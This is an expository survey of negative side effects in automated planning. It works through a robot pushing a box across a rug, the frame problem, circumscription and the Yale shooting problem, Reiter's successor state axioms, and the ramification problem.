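# Negative side effects in automated planning, from the frame problem to multi-agent systems

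## Planning agents and what counts as a side effect

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a description of the current situation, a description of the actions available to an agent, and a goal. It returns a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal if the descriptions are correct. The agent may be a robot, a vehicle or a piece of software.

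Carrying out a plan nearly always changes more than the goal specifies. A robot that fetches coffee ends up in another room with less charge in its battery, and it may have left a door open on the way. Researchers call these extra changes side effects, and negative side effects when people do not want them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists avoiding negative side effects as one of five practical research problems, focusing mostly on learning systems. By then, planning researchers had been working on parts of the same problem for decades under other names.

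### States, actions and plans

Most planners still use notation that goes back to a robot program at the Stanford Research Institute, which Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described in *STRIPS* before they had finished building it. The robot had to rearrange objects and navigate among them. Given a world model (a set of logical statements about where things were), a set of operators and a goal, the program searched for a chain of operators that would produce a world model where the goal held. Nilsson and Fikes distinguished the operators, which change the world model during planning, from the corresponding routines, which move the robot. A side effect happens when the routines run, and a planner can predict it only if somebody has written it into the operators.

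*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) sets out the simplified planning formalism now in use. Its basic unit is the fluent, a fact about the world that can change from one state to the next, such as whether a rug is clean. A state is the set of fluents that are true at a given moment, and all others count as false. A planning problem ⟨F, I, A, G⟩ consists of the fluents F, the initial state I, the actions A, and the goal G, a set of fluents that must be true at the end.

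Each action a comes with three lists. Pre(a) contains its preconditions, the fluents that must be true before the agent can take the action. Add(a) contains the fluents that the action makes true, and Del(a) those that it makes false. The next state follows from the present state s by one rule:

δ(s, a) = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a) if Pre(a) ⊆ s, and undefined otherwise.

To apply an action, the planner checks its preconditions, removes the fluents the action deletes, and inserts those it adds. Under the frame assumption, all other fluents stay unchanged. A plan is a sequence of actions that the planner can apply in order from the initial state I, ending in a state that contains every fluent in the goal G.

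That definition does not restrict the rest of the final state. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, observed that planning researchers generally treat all plans that reach the goal as equally good, though they often prefer shorter ones.

### A box, a rug and two routes

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, use the example of a robot that must push a box from a place L1 to a place L2 as quickly as possible. A rug lies on the short route, and pushing the box over it makes it dirty. (The example has a forerunner in Amodei and colleagues, whose robot moves a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its path.)

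To turn this into a STRIPS problem, suppose that the short route has a single stop between L1 and L2, the rug itself, and that the way round has two stops, P and Q, both on bare floor. The initial state is {robot-at-L1, box-at-L1, rug-clean} and the goal is {box-at-L2}. The action of pushing the box from L1 onto the rug then has these lists:

- Pre: robot-at-L1, box-at-L1
- Del: robot-at-L1, box-at-L1, rug-clean
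- Add: robot-at-rug, box-at-rug

Applying the rule to the initial state removes all three fluents and produces {robot-at-rug, box-at-rug}. A second push, from the rug to L2, produces {robot-at-L2, box-at-L2}. This state contains the goal, so the two pushes form a plan. The route through P and Q takes three pushes and ends in {robot-at-L2, box-at-L2, rug-clean}, which also contains the goal. A planner that prefers shorter plans returns the two-push plan over the rug.

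Apart from rug-clean, the lists above match the ones Nilsson and Fikes wrote for their push operator, which dealt only with positions. With their operator, the planner would return the same two pushes, and the predicted final state would still contain a clean rug.

### When actions can fail

In STRIPS, every push succeeds. Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot that reaches the next location 90% of the time and otherwise stays where it was. If the box robot's pushes succeeded at the same rate, the two-push plan would deliver the box only 81% of the time when carried out without checking whether each push had worked.

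The usual model for such cases is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for each state and action, and a reward function that assigns numbers to states or actions. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything from the past that is relevant to predicting the future. An agent that can observe the state needs a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in each state. If a robot's push fails, the robot is in the same state as before, so the policy prescribes the same push again.

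A common way to score one run of the process is to add up rewards minus costs, with later ones counting for less:

V = Σ γᵗ (R(sₜ) − C(sₜ, aₜ))

Here R is the reward for the state at step t, C is the cost of the action the agent takes there, and γ is a discount factor below 1. An optimal policy maximizes expected V. Suppose C is one unit of time for each push, a push works nine times in ten, and discounting is slight enough to ignore. The rug route then takes an average of 2/0.9, or about 2.2 units, and the bare-floor route takes about 3.3, so the optimal policy crosses the rug.

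Classical STRIPS-style planning is a special case of this in which each action has at most one outcome in a given state, the planner knows the initial state, and it is rewarded only for reaching the goal. Much of what follows about the rug therefore holds in both settings.

In their experiments, Saisubramanian and colleagues model the room as a grid of 15 by 15 cells. Each state is a tuple ⟨x, y, b, c⟩ that gives the robot's coordinates, whether it is pushing the box, and the type of surface in its current cell. The state therefore includes whether the robot is on a rug, but not the rug's condition.

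### Two definitions

Klassen and colleagues define a side effect as any change to the state that executing the plan causes and the goal did not explicitly prescribe. In STRIPS, side effects can be counted. A fluent is a side effect if it was false at the start, is true at the end and does not appear in the goal. The loss of any fluent that was true at the start is also a side effect. The two pushes over the rug have four side effects: the robot is at L2, the robot is no longer at L1, the box is no longer at L1, and the rug is no longer clean. The three pushes round the rug have only the first three.

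The count is deliberately crude. It compares only the first and last states, so the box's brief stay on the rug does not count. The box's absence from L1 does count, even though any plan that gets the box to L2 must remove it from L1. The count also doesn't measure whether anyone minds the change. Klassen and colleagues leave that judgment to the people and agents whom the change affects. In their example, a robot finishes its plan still holding a screwdriver, which may suit the robot but hinder everyone else who needs one.

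Saisubramanian and colleagues define negative side effects as "undesirable, unmodeled effects" of an agent's actions on its environment. They also formalise them as events that a given course of behaviour produces with some probability. An effect counts only if somebody does not want it and the agent's model leaves it out. The robot's arrival at L2 meets neither condition, while the dirty rug meets both as long as the model contains nothing about dirt.

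Taken literally, the two definitions disagree about the rug. The STRIPS count uses the rule δ to compute the final state, so it includes only changes that appear in the action lists, whereas an unmodelled effect is by definition one that does not appear there. If rug-clean is on the delete list, the dirt is a side effect for Klassen and colleagues but, strictly, not a negative side effect for Saisubramanian and colleagues. Removing rug-clean from the list reverses both classifications.

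The term is also used more loosely. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, an earlier survey by the same three researchers (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones, with no condition about the model. The dirty rug qualifies either way under this definition. The stricter definitions are still worth distinguishing because they reflect different kinds of failure.

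### Two causes

An agent can dirty the rug because its objective is underspecified, meaning that the goal or reward function leaves out something people care about, or because its incomplete model omits the effect. Klassen and colleagues address only underspecified objectives, not inaccurate or incomplete domain descriptions. Amodei and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI accidents in general. They argue that a wrong objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data, while a correct one can still lead to harm if the training data are poor or the model is not expressive enough. They classify side effects as a problem of wrong objectives.

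*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) offers a test for which side effects come from the reward function. They are the ones that would still occur if an oracle found an optimal policy for the reward function as written. In the box problem, an oracle with full knowledge of the rug would still send the robot across it if the reward depended only on time.

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that must turn off a switch as quickly as is safely possible. The quickest path crosses a carpet and gets it dirty. The robot has the complete MDP, so it can predict the dirt. It lacks only information about whether its user allows the carpet to change. The box problem above is the same kind of case if one takes the goal {box-at-L2} at face value. The planner computes a final state without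 rug-clean, finds box-at-L2 in it, and returns the plan. Amodei and colleagues describe an objective of this sort as implicitly expressing indifference to the rest of the environment, so even a tiny advantage for the task can justify a large disruption. In the box problem, the advantage is one push. Better sensors would not help, because an agent may observe the scratch it has made on a wall without knowing that the scratch is undesirable, as Saisubramanian and colleagues point out in their survey.

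In the opposite case, the goal is complete but the model is wrong. Suppose the goal is {box-at-L2, rug-clean}, but rug-clean is missing from the push action's delete list. The rule now predicts {robot-at-rug, box-at-rug, rug-clean} after the first push and {robot-at-L2, box-at-L2, rug-clean} after the second. Both parts of the goal appear to hold, so the planner returns the short route, and the real rug ends up dirty. An MDP can go wrong in the same way. Its reward function may heavily penalize a dirty rug, but if no transition in the model leads to a dirty rug, the penalty doesn't affect any policy's expected value.

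The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues argues that an agent can cause negative side effects even when its objective is right. In its example, self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls standing in the road because engineers had programmed them not to run into obstacles. The objective was reasonable, but the cars' software lacked the information that a car can edge forward to startle the birds and then drive on, until engineers added it.

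Leaving features out of a model can be a practical choice as well as a careless one. Every true-or-false fluent doubles the number of possible states, so omitting rug-clean halves it. Boutilier and colleagues note that analysts in operations research often build models by hand that ignore features they consider irrelevant. Klassen and colleagues describe a similar practice in classical planning, where people typically design domains for specific tasks, often without the symbols needed to represent many side effects. They suggest this may be why the classical planning literature has paid so little attention to underspecified objectives, since a goal can't leave much out when the description contains only boxes and places.

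The four combinations come out as follows, on the assumption that a clean rug is worth more than one extra push.

| | Objective includes the rug | Objective leaves the rug out |
|---|---|---|
| Model includes the dirt | The robot goes round | The robot crosses, and its planner predicted the dirt |
| Model leaves the dirt out | The robot crosses, and its planner predicted a clean rug | The robot crosses, and its planner predicted nothing about dirt |

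Saisubramanian and colleagues begin with the case in the bottom right cell, where the designers asked only for speed and overlooked that pushing a box across a rug dirties it. Correcting only one of these faults is not enough. The robot will still cross the rug if it learns that pushing the box dirties it but its objective counts only time, or if it is penalized for dirty rugs but its model doesn't predict that pushing the box will dirty one.

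One way around this is to penalize the action instead of the outcome. Saisubramanian and colleagues leave the transition function unchanged and have the agent learn a penalty for particular actions in particular states, such as pushing the box while on a rug. The robot can then avoid the rug without representing dirt, provided that its state description distinguishes rug from bare floor.

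## The frame problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged

In STRIPS, a fluent that an action neither adds nor deletes carries over into the next state, but logic has no such rule. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes encountered this problem in 1969, when they tried to prove that a person could get into conversation with someone by looking up a telephone number and dialling it. Their axioms described what looking up a number achieves, but did not imply that the caller would still have a telephone afterwards or that the other person would still be at home. McCarthy and Hayes had to add both as extra hypotheses, which they admitted were ad hoc. The frame problem is the problem of describing the effects of actions in logic without adding a large number of such hypotheses.

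### What effect axioms leave open

McCarthy and Hayes used the situation calculus, which *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) describes as the first formalism devoted to reasoning about actions. It uses first-order logic (the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some") to describe a world that changes. Brachman and Levesque's *Actions* (2005) writes S₀ for the initial situation and do(a, s) for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. Each fluent takes a situation as its last argument, so RugClean(S₀) means the rug is clean at the start.

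Take the robot that has to get its box from L1 to L2 and can avoid the rug by going through P and Q. An effect axiom for its first push on the way round is:

BoxAt(P, do(push(L1, P), s))

Suppose that the rug is clean in S₀. It seems obvious that the rug is still clean after this push, but that does not follow. A sentence follows from a set of axioms only if it is true in every model of them, meaning every possible state of affairs that makes all the axioms true. In one such model, the box arrives at P and the rug turns dirty at the same moment. The effect axiom concerns only the box, so it doesn't exclude this. A frame axiom does:

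RugClean(s) → RugClean(do(push(L1, P), s))

With two more like it, for the pushes from P to Q and from Q to L2, one can prove that the rug is clean at the end.

The robot's task needs no frame axioms. Each push requires the robot and the box to be where that push starts, and the previous push has put them there. The effect axioms are therefore enough to prove that the box reaches L2 by either route. In this small problem, only reasoning about the rug, which is not part of the task, requires frame axioms.

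The trouble is the number of frame axioms. The box problem has eleven fluents (five places for the robot, five for the box, and the clean rug) and five pushes, which makes 55 pairs of an action and a fluent. The pushes change the fluent in 21 of these pairs and leave it unchanged in the other 34. Each of the 34 needs two frame axioms, one to keep a true fluent true and one to keep a false fluent false, for a total of 68. Adding a hundred facts about vases, lamps and doors that no push affects would leave the number of effects at 21 but raise the number of frame axioms to 1,068.

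In general, m actions and n fluents need on the order of m times n frame axioms, since most actions leave most fluents unchanged. Hayes later expressed the feeling that there should be an economical way to state what an action changes without also listing everything it doesn't, and *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* quotes him at its start. Brachman and Levesque make this demand more precise by asking for a systematic procedure that generates the frame axioms from the effect axioms and, if possible, a compact way to write the result. Anyone adding an action would then have to describe only its effects, and could not leave out a frame axiom by accident.

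### The STRIPS frame assumption

STRIPS moves persistence out of the axioms and into the program, whose update rule changes only the fluents on an action's lists. Researchers call this the "sleeping dog" strategy, after the advice to let sleeping dogs lie. The hundred extra facts about the room then add almost no work, because the lists for each push stay the same length and the planner doesn't have to check the lamps to conclude that they are still on.

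This approach relies on assumptions that are not in the lists. One is that the lists are complete, which is false when rug-clean is missing from the delete list. Another is that only the robot's actions change the world. If someone walks across the rug in muddy shoes between two pushes, the description becomes out of date, and the update rule keeps it that way.

Murray Shanahan's *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates another difficulty for the strategy. A robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard and updates the cup's position. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too, but the robot's description still has it in the cupboard. Basic STRIPS includes such indirect effects in the next state only if someone has put them on the action's add and delete lists.

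A STRIPS planner also cannot represent a robot that doesn't know whether the rug is clean, because a STRIPS state treats every fluent it doesn't contain as false. Logic can represent this simply by leaving both RugClean(S₀) and its negation out of the axioms, which is a good reason to express persistence in the logic itself.

### Minimising change, and the Yale shooting problem

Logicians wanted to state as a default that an action leaves a fact unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. This default is usually called the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express it directly because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that a new axiom never cancels an old conclusion. Suppose one axiom is that moving an object does not change its colour, and a later axiom is that moving a white chair into a pot of blue paint does change its colour. In classical logic, the later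 axiom contradicts the first instead of making an exception to it.

McCarthy's proposal was to make room for exceptions with a predicate Ab, for "abnormal". Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, set out the idea before testing it. A single axiom replaces all the frame axioms (here Holds(f, s) means that fact f is true in situation s):

Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, do(a, s))

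A fact survives an action unless it is abnormal with respect to that action in that situation. The effect axioms list the known abnormalities. For example, the fact that the rug is clean is abnormal when the robot pushes a box onto it. McCarthy then applied circumscription, a technique that makes a predicate true of as few things as the axioms permit. It considers only the minimal models, those whose set of abnormalities has no proper subset that would also satisfy the axioms. A conclusion follows if it is true in all the minimal models. No axiom requires the rug's cleanness to be abnormal when the robot pushes the box to P instead, so in the minimal models it isn't, and the rug stays clean.

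Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, both at Yale, tried this on a story with one person and one gun. The person is alive in S₀. Someone loads the gun, waits, and shoots. Besides the persistence axiom above, there are three others:

- Holds(alive, S₀)
- Holds(loaded, do(load, s))
- Holds(loaded, s) → Ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ Holds(dead, do(shoot, s))

Waiting has no effects in these axioms. The gun should therefore stay loaded during the wait, and the person should die. Hanks and McDermott found that the axioms have two minimal models:

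| Situation | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| S₀, at the start | Alive | Alive |
| S₁, after loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| S₂, after waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| S₃, after shooting | Dead | Alive |
| Only abnormality | Ab(alive, shoot, S₂) | Ab(loaded, wait, S₁) |

Every model has at least one abnormality. If the wait is normal, the gun is still loaded in S₂, and the shooting axiom then makes the shot abnormal. The models in both columns have exactly one abnormality, and neither model's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so circumscription does not favor the intended model. It yields only what holds in both models, which is that the person is alive up to S₂ and either alive or dead in S₃.

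The unintended model comes from reasoning backwards. If we first assume that the shot is normal, so that the person survives it, then the gun cannot have been loaded in S₂. It was loaded in S₁, so it must have become unloaded during the wait, which is an abnormality. Reasoning forwards from S₀ produces the intended model. Hanks and McDermott obtained the same two outcomes in Reiter's default logic and in McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic, so the problem was not specific to circumscription.

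The same problem can arise with the rug. Suppose that crossing it does harm only when the robot's wheels are muddy, and the robot drives through a puddle, waits, and crosses. In one minimal model the rug gets dirty, while in the other the mud vanishes during the wait and the rug stays clean, so circumscription alone could not predict the damage.

Yoav Shoham proposed preferring models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which selects the death over the unloading. Vladimir Lifschitz devised a version of circumscription that could express such an ordering. Hanks and McDermott were unimpressed, and their reason seems fair. Circumscription had been attractive because one simple, general device would produce the right inferences, but now somebody had to work out the right inferences first and then find an axiom to match. They also noted that preferring later abnormalities is not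 always sensible. If several years pass between the loading and the shot, one might reasonably assume that the gun is no longer loaded.

*Reasoning About Action and Change* concludes that approaches based on minimising change are very complex and cannot deduce everything one would expect. This is too sweeping if it is meant to cover every use of circumscription. Shanahan later gave a circumscriptive solution in another formalism, the event calculus, and applied it to benchmark problems that included concurrent actions and continuous change. His version reduces to predicate completion, which treats the listed sufficient conditions as the only ones. Reiter's solution uses much the same step.

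### Successor state axioms

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, stayed within classical logic. He asked which actions can change each fluent, rather than what each action changes. Soutchanski (2025) goes through the construction in stages in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*. For the rug, the construction works as follows.

Add an action, wash, that cleans the rug. There are now two kinds of effect on RugClean, one positive and one negative. Rewrite them so that each covers any action a whatever:

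- a = wash → RugClean(do(a, s))
- ∃x (a = push(x, rug)) → ¬RugClean(do(a, s))

The second line covers a push onto the rug from any place x. Next comes the completeness assumption, that these two lines include every way in which an action can change the fluent. For a rug that gets dirty, this becomes:

RugClean(s) ∧ ¬RugClean(do(a, s)) → ∃x (a = push(x, rug))

If the rug was clean before an action and isn't afterwards, the action was a push onto the rug. A matching formula makes washing the only explanation for a dirty rug that becomes clean. Brachman and Levesque point out that these "explanation closure" axioms are frame axioms in another form. The first formula, for example, implies that a clean rug stays clean after any action that is not a push onto it. Because this formula in effect applies to all actions, it replaces a separate frame axiom for every harmless action.

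Putting the pieces together gives the successor state axiom for the rug:

RugClean(do(a, s)) ↔ a = wash ∨ (RugClean(s) ∧ ¬∃x (a = push(x, rug)))

The rug is clean after an action if and only if the action was washing it, or it was clean already and the action was not a push onto it. The general form for a fluent F with arguments x is:

F(x, do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x, a, s))

γ⁺ is the condition under which action a makes F true in situation s, and γ⁻ is the condition under which it makes F false. The two conditions must never hold together. The logic also needs axioms stating that actions with different names are different actions, and likewise for places. Otherwise it could not rule out that push(L1, P) is the same action as push(L1, rug), and it would again leave open what happens to the rug.

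Under the STRIPS rule, a fluent belongs to the next state if the action adds it, or if it was there before and the action does not delete it. Reiter's axiom has the same structure but is organised by fluent instead of by action. Because γ⁺ and γ⁻ can be formulas rather than just list entries, an axiom can include the condition that a box dirties the rug only if the wheels are muddy. The description of the initial situation can also be incomplete. Even if no axiom settles whether the rug is clean in S₀, one can still prove that it will be dirty after the push from L1 onto it.

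Applying the axiom once per action predicts the outcome of a plan. On the route around the rug, none of the three pushes is onto it, so RugClean stays true from S₀ to the end. On the short route, the first push makes RugClean false, and the second cannot restore it. The same axioms support regression, which works backwards from a condition at the end of a plan to an equivalent condition at the start.

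Soutchanski counts F + A axioms for F fluents and A actions (one successor state axiom per fluent and one precondition axiom per action), compared with roughly 2 × F × A frame axioms. The fuller version of the box problem, with its hundred extra facts and the washing action, therefore needs 111 + 6 = 117 axioms, whereas the explicit approach needs 1,288 frame axioms plus the effect axioms. Soutchanski's count leaves out the axioms about names, whose number grows with the square of the number of actions, but 15 short inequalities are enough for six actions.

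The new axioms would save little if they were very long. Brachman and Levesque answer that the length of each is roughly proportional to the number of actions that affect its fluent, which is usually small. But *Situation Calculus by Term Rewriting* (2020) raises the case of a fluent that thousands or millions of actions can change, whose successor state axiom would be huge. The cleanliness of a rug in a public building might be an example, since nearly everything that happens on the rug leaves some dirt.

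### What the completeness assumption costs

Reiter called his approach "a simple solution (sometimes)" in his paper's full title. Soutchanski explains "sometimes" by listing what the solution covers, which is simple, deterministic actions performed one at a time, with no durations and no constraints that produce hidden indirect effects. Brachman and Levesque give pushing an object from A to B as an example of a continuous action that this version of the situation calculus cannot represent. Even the box robot therefore has to be simplified, and the axioms above treat its push as an instantaneous change in the box's location.

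The completeness assumption matters more for side effects. Suppose that the engineer who wrote the axioms never thought of dirt. There is then no action that makes RugClean false, and the successor state axiom shrinks to:

RugClean(do(a, s)) ↔ a = wash ∨ RugClean(s)

From this one can prove that a clean rug stays clean when the short route is taken. Effect axioms alone left the rug's condition after the push undetermined. Reiter's method determines it, but gives the wrong answer if the list of effects is incomplete. STRIPS does the same with an incomplete delete list, and any compact solution has to take the absence of a listed effect to mean that nothing changed. Roboticists still accept this trade-off. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) builds on successor state axioms and notes that they implicitly rule out any change apart from the listed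 effects.

Logic can't determine whether the list is complete, because that depends on facts about the world. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* defends an approach based on explanation closure, but suggests that the approach's ultimate limitation may be the lack of a uniform way to decide which agents can affect which fluents in a given domain.

### How far the problem is solved

Shanahan writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the technical frame problem is "more-or-less solved". Several workable solutions exist, some monotonic and some not, and he no longer considers it a serious obstacle even for researchers who work strictly in logic. He wrote a book called *Solving the Frame Problem*, so he is not a neutral judge, but the evidence supports him. Given a correct and complete list of effects, a program can derive what stays the same without a frame axiom for every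 pair of action and property.

Philosophers adopted the name for a wider problem, which is how the robot, after taking the cup from the cupboard, could ever determine that it has revised every belief that needed revising. Shanahan regards this problem as still open for anyone who explains the mind as computation over sentence-like representations. The philosopher Jerry Fodor compared it to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. Checking only the relevant beliefs doesn't solve it, because relevance depends on the context, which the robot would also have to work out.

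Fodor also attacked the law of inertia. He defined every particle in the universe as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on, so turning on the fridge changes a fact about every particle. Successor state axioms handle this easily, since one short formula covers all the fridgeons. But whether most actions leave most things unchanged depends on which predicates one allows. The same must be true of any measure of side effects that counts changed fluents, as the basic definition of Klassen and colleagues does. The dirty box causes one side effect if a single fluent describes the rug, but may cause fifty if each square of the rug has its own fluent.

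### Predicting persistence and preferring it

None of these solutions gives a robot a reason to keep the rug clean. A frame axiom is a prediction about how an action will affect the rug. A robot with the correct successor state axiom has solved the frame problem for this domain and can prove that the short route leaves the rug dirty, but if its goal mentions only the box, it takes that route anyway.

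In the frame problem, "minimising change" is a way to infer the effects of given actions, although the phrase sounds like a policy of caution. Hanks and McDermott take the events as given and ask which facts are true once they have occurred. Circumscription compares different models of a fixed sequence of actions and keeps those with the least abnormality. An agent designed to avoid side effects has to compare different sequences of actions and prefer one that actually changes less.

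Confusing the two could make a robot more dangerous. If the robot with muddy wheels waits and then crosses three rugs in a row, the accurate prediction is that it dirties all three, which makes three abnormalities. The prediction that the mud vanishes during the wait has only one. A program that believed whichever prediction contained the fewest changes would conclude that the robot could safely cross.

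A robot that prefers a clean rug still needs good predictions to keep it clean. If its goal is to have the box at L2 and the rug clean, effect axioms alone don't let it prove that any sequence of pushes will work, because they don't rule out the rug ending up dirty even when the box goes around it. With the successor state axiom, the robot can prove that three pushes across the bare floor achieve the goal, and it makes them. It has the same knowledge of actions as the robot that ruined the rug and differs only in its goal.

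## The ramification problem of predicting indirect effects

A successor state axiom predicts correctly only if its author has listed every effect, and some effects are hard to list because they follow from other effects. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) gives the example of flipping a switch. The action itself changes only the switch's position. But the switch may turn off a lamp, and somebody in the dark room may then run into a chair, which falls into a television set, which implodes and sets off the fire alarm. Nobody could write all of this into the description of flipping a switch, and most of it depends on what else is in the room.

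The alternative is to write general laws of the domain and have the program derive their consequences. A domain constraint, also called a state constraint, is a formula that is true in every possible state, such as one stating that the lamp is on exactly when its circuit is closed. An indirect effect, or ramification, is a change that follows from an action's direct effects through a law of the domain. The ramification problem is how to predict indirect effects without listing them for each action.

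Papers often trace the problem to a 1987 thesis by J. J. Finger, as Thielscher (1995) did in *Computing Ramifications by Postprocessing*. Two years later he corrected this attribution. Finger's thesis was about using the logical consequences of a goal to narrow the search for a plan, and Matthew Ginsberg and David Smith, inspired by it, named the ramification problem. Strass and Thielscher (2013), in *A general first-order solution to the ramification problem with cycles*, credit Ginsberg and Smith's 1988 work with the main observation that solving the frame problem creates the ramification problem. If an action produces only its direct effects and everything else persists, the resulting state may violate a constraint. Ginsberg and Smith tried to repair such states by inferring the missing effects from the constraints.

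### The suitcase

Fangzhen Lin's suitcase example shows why constraints are not enough. The suitcase has two latches, and its lid is open exactly when both latches are up:

open ↔ up1 ∧ up2

At the start, the first latch is up, the second is down, and the lid is closed. Somebody lifts the second latch. The direct effect is up2, and if nothing else changes, both latches are up and the lid is closed, which the constraint forbids. There are four conceivable next states in which the second latch is up:

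| First latch | Lid | Allowed by the constraint? | Changes besides the second latch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Closed | No | None |
| Up | Open | Yes | The lid opens |
| Down | Closed | Yes | The first latch drops |
| Down | Open | No | The lid opens and the first latch drops |

Minimal change, the principle behind circumscription, gives no reason to prefer either of the two allowed states in the table. Each state has one change besides the direct effect, and neither state's set of changes contains the other's. Under this principle, lifting one latch may therefore open the suitcase or make the other latch fall down.

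Adding more logic to the constraint doesn't help. The constraint implies that if both latches are up, the lid is open. In classical logic, this is equivalent to "if the second latch is up and the lid is closed, the first latch is down". Both versions are true in every possible state. Someone who sees a closed lid and one raised latch can correctly infer from the second version that the other latch is down, but that version doesn't describe anything that moves the latch. McCain and Turner (1997) make the general point in *Causal Theories of Action and Change* that a state constraint excludes certain states as impossible but contains no information about causes.

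One early remedy was to sort facts into two classes and let those in the second change more readily than those in the first. With the latches in the first class and the lid in the second, the lid opens and the latch stays up. Thielscher found a circuit for which this remedy fails. When its first switch is up, it connects a lamp, which lights if the second switch is closed. When the first switch is down, it connects a relay, which activates if the third switch is closed and then pulls the second switch open. Suppose the first switch is down, the second is closed, and somebody closes the third. The relay should pull the second switch open, but the constraints also allow the first switch to move up by itself, so that the relay stays off and the lamp lights. If all the switches are in the first class, the two outcomes are tied again, because each changes one switch that nobody touched.

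The second switch affects the lamp but is itself affected by the relay, so it is both a cause and an effect. Thielscher concedes that a third class would solve this problem for this circuit, but similar switches would then belong to different classes. Whoever chose the classes would also have to work out much of the circuit's behaviour beforehand, which the program was supposed to do.

### Lin's "caused" predicate

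Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, added causation to the situation calculus as a predicate. Caused(p, v, s) means that something, which the predicate does not specify, causes fact p to have truth value v in situation s. The suitcase then needs this rule:

Holds(up1, s) ∧ Holds(up2, s) → Caused(open, true, s)

Lin's own version of the suitcase does not include the rule that either latch being down causes open to be false. Adding this rule makes the lid open exactly when both latches are up. The prediction then takes four steps.

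1. The effect axiom for lifting the second latch makes Caused(up2, true) hold in the new situation.
2. Lin applies circumscription to Caused. Since no axiom gives a cause for the first latch to drop, nothing causes it to drop.
3. A successor state axiom, in which Caused takes the place of Reiter's conditions γ⁺ and γ⁻, carries facts forward. The first latch therefore stays up.
4. Both latches are now up, so the rule applies and the lid opens.

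The rule still implies its contrapositive, that if nothing causes the lid to be open, the latches are not both up. This is harmless because it provides no cause for a latch to fall, and a latch keeps its position unless something causes it to move.

In a 1998 online debate about *Ramifications and sufficient causes*, Peter Grünwald complained that it was unclear what has to happen in the world for "caused" to be true. It could mean that the latches being up causes the lid to be open, or that *putting* them up does. He preferred a predicate for interventions, which are events that set a fact to a value. Vladimir Lifschitz defended Lin by citing the philosopher John Searle's remark that gravity explains why a table presses on a rug, though gravity is not an event. Grünwald agreed that causation is broader than intervention, and he thought the two predicates were formally almost the same. Whether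 an effect follows from a condition or from a change still matters in some cases below.

### Rules that work in one direction

In the same year as Lin, McCain and Turner, in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, replaced constraints with one-way rules of inference. The rule φ ⇒ ψ allows a program to derive ψ once it has φ, but not to derive ¬φ from ¬ψ. The suitcase has three:

- up1 ∧ up2 ⇒ open
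- ¬up1 ⇒ ¬open
- ¬up2 ⇒ ¬open

Let S be the old state, S′ a candidate for the next one, E the direct effects of the action, and C the set of rules. The candidate is acceptable if

S′ = {L : (S ∩ S′) ∪ E ⊢_C L}

where L ranges over facts and their negations. In other words, take whatever the old state and the candidate have in common, add the direct effects, and derive all one can with the rules. The result must be exactly the candidate. Every fact in the new state thus has to persist from before, belong to the direct effects, or follow from these by a rule.

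The state in which the lid opens shares only up1 with the old state. Adding the direct effect, up2, gives {up1, up2}, from which the first rule derives open, so this candidate passes. The state in which the first latch drops shares only ¬open with the old state. Adding up2 gives {¬open, up2}, from which the rules cannot derive ¬up1, so this candidate fails.

This definition also identifies actions that cannot be performed. In a common test case, a turkey must be alive to walk. Suppose the turkey is dead and someone tries an action whose direct effect is to make it walk. Under minimal change with the constraint "walking implies alive", the action succeeds and brings the turkey back to life. McCain and Turner's rule, ¬alive ⇒ ¬walking, cannot be used to derive "alive", so no next state is acceptable and the action is impossible.

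In another of McCain and Turner's examples, an emperor has decreed that at most one of two blocks may be yellow. The second block is already yellow, and somebody wants to paint the first one yellow too. If the decree is an ordinary constraint, doing so changes the colour of the second block. McCain and Turner instead write the decree as a rule that derives a contradiction from two yellow blocks, which makes the action impossible. The same formula can therefore describe either a consequence of an action or a reason the action can't happen, and whoever writes the domain has to choose.

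### Passing effects along

Thielscher's method resembles a simulation. It first applies an action's direct effects, which may produce an impossible state. It then repairs this state one change at a time, using causal relationships of the form "ε causes ρ if Φ". Such a relationship applies when the change ε has occurred, the condition Φ holds, and ρ is not yet true. The method records the changes so far alongside the state.

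For the suitcase, the intermediate state is {up1, up2, ¬open} and the record of changes is {up2}. Applying the relationship "up2 causes open if up1" changes the state to {up1, up2, open} and the record to {up2, open}. The constraint now holds and the process stops.

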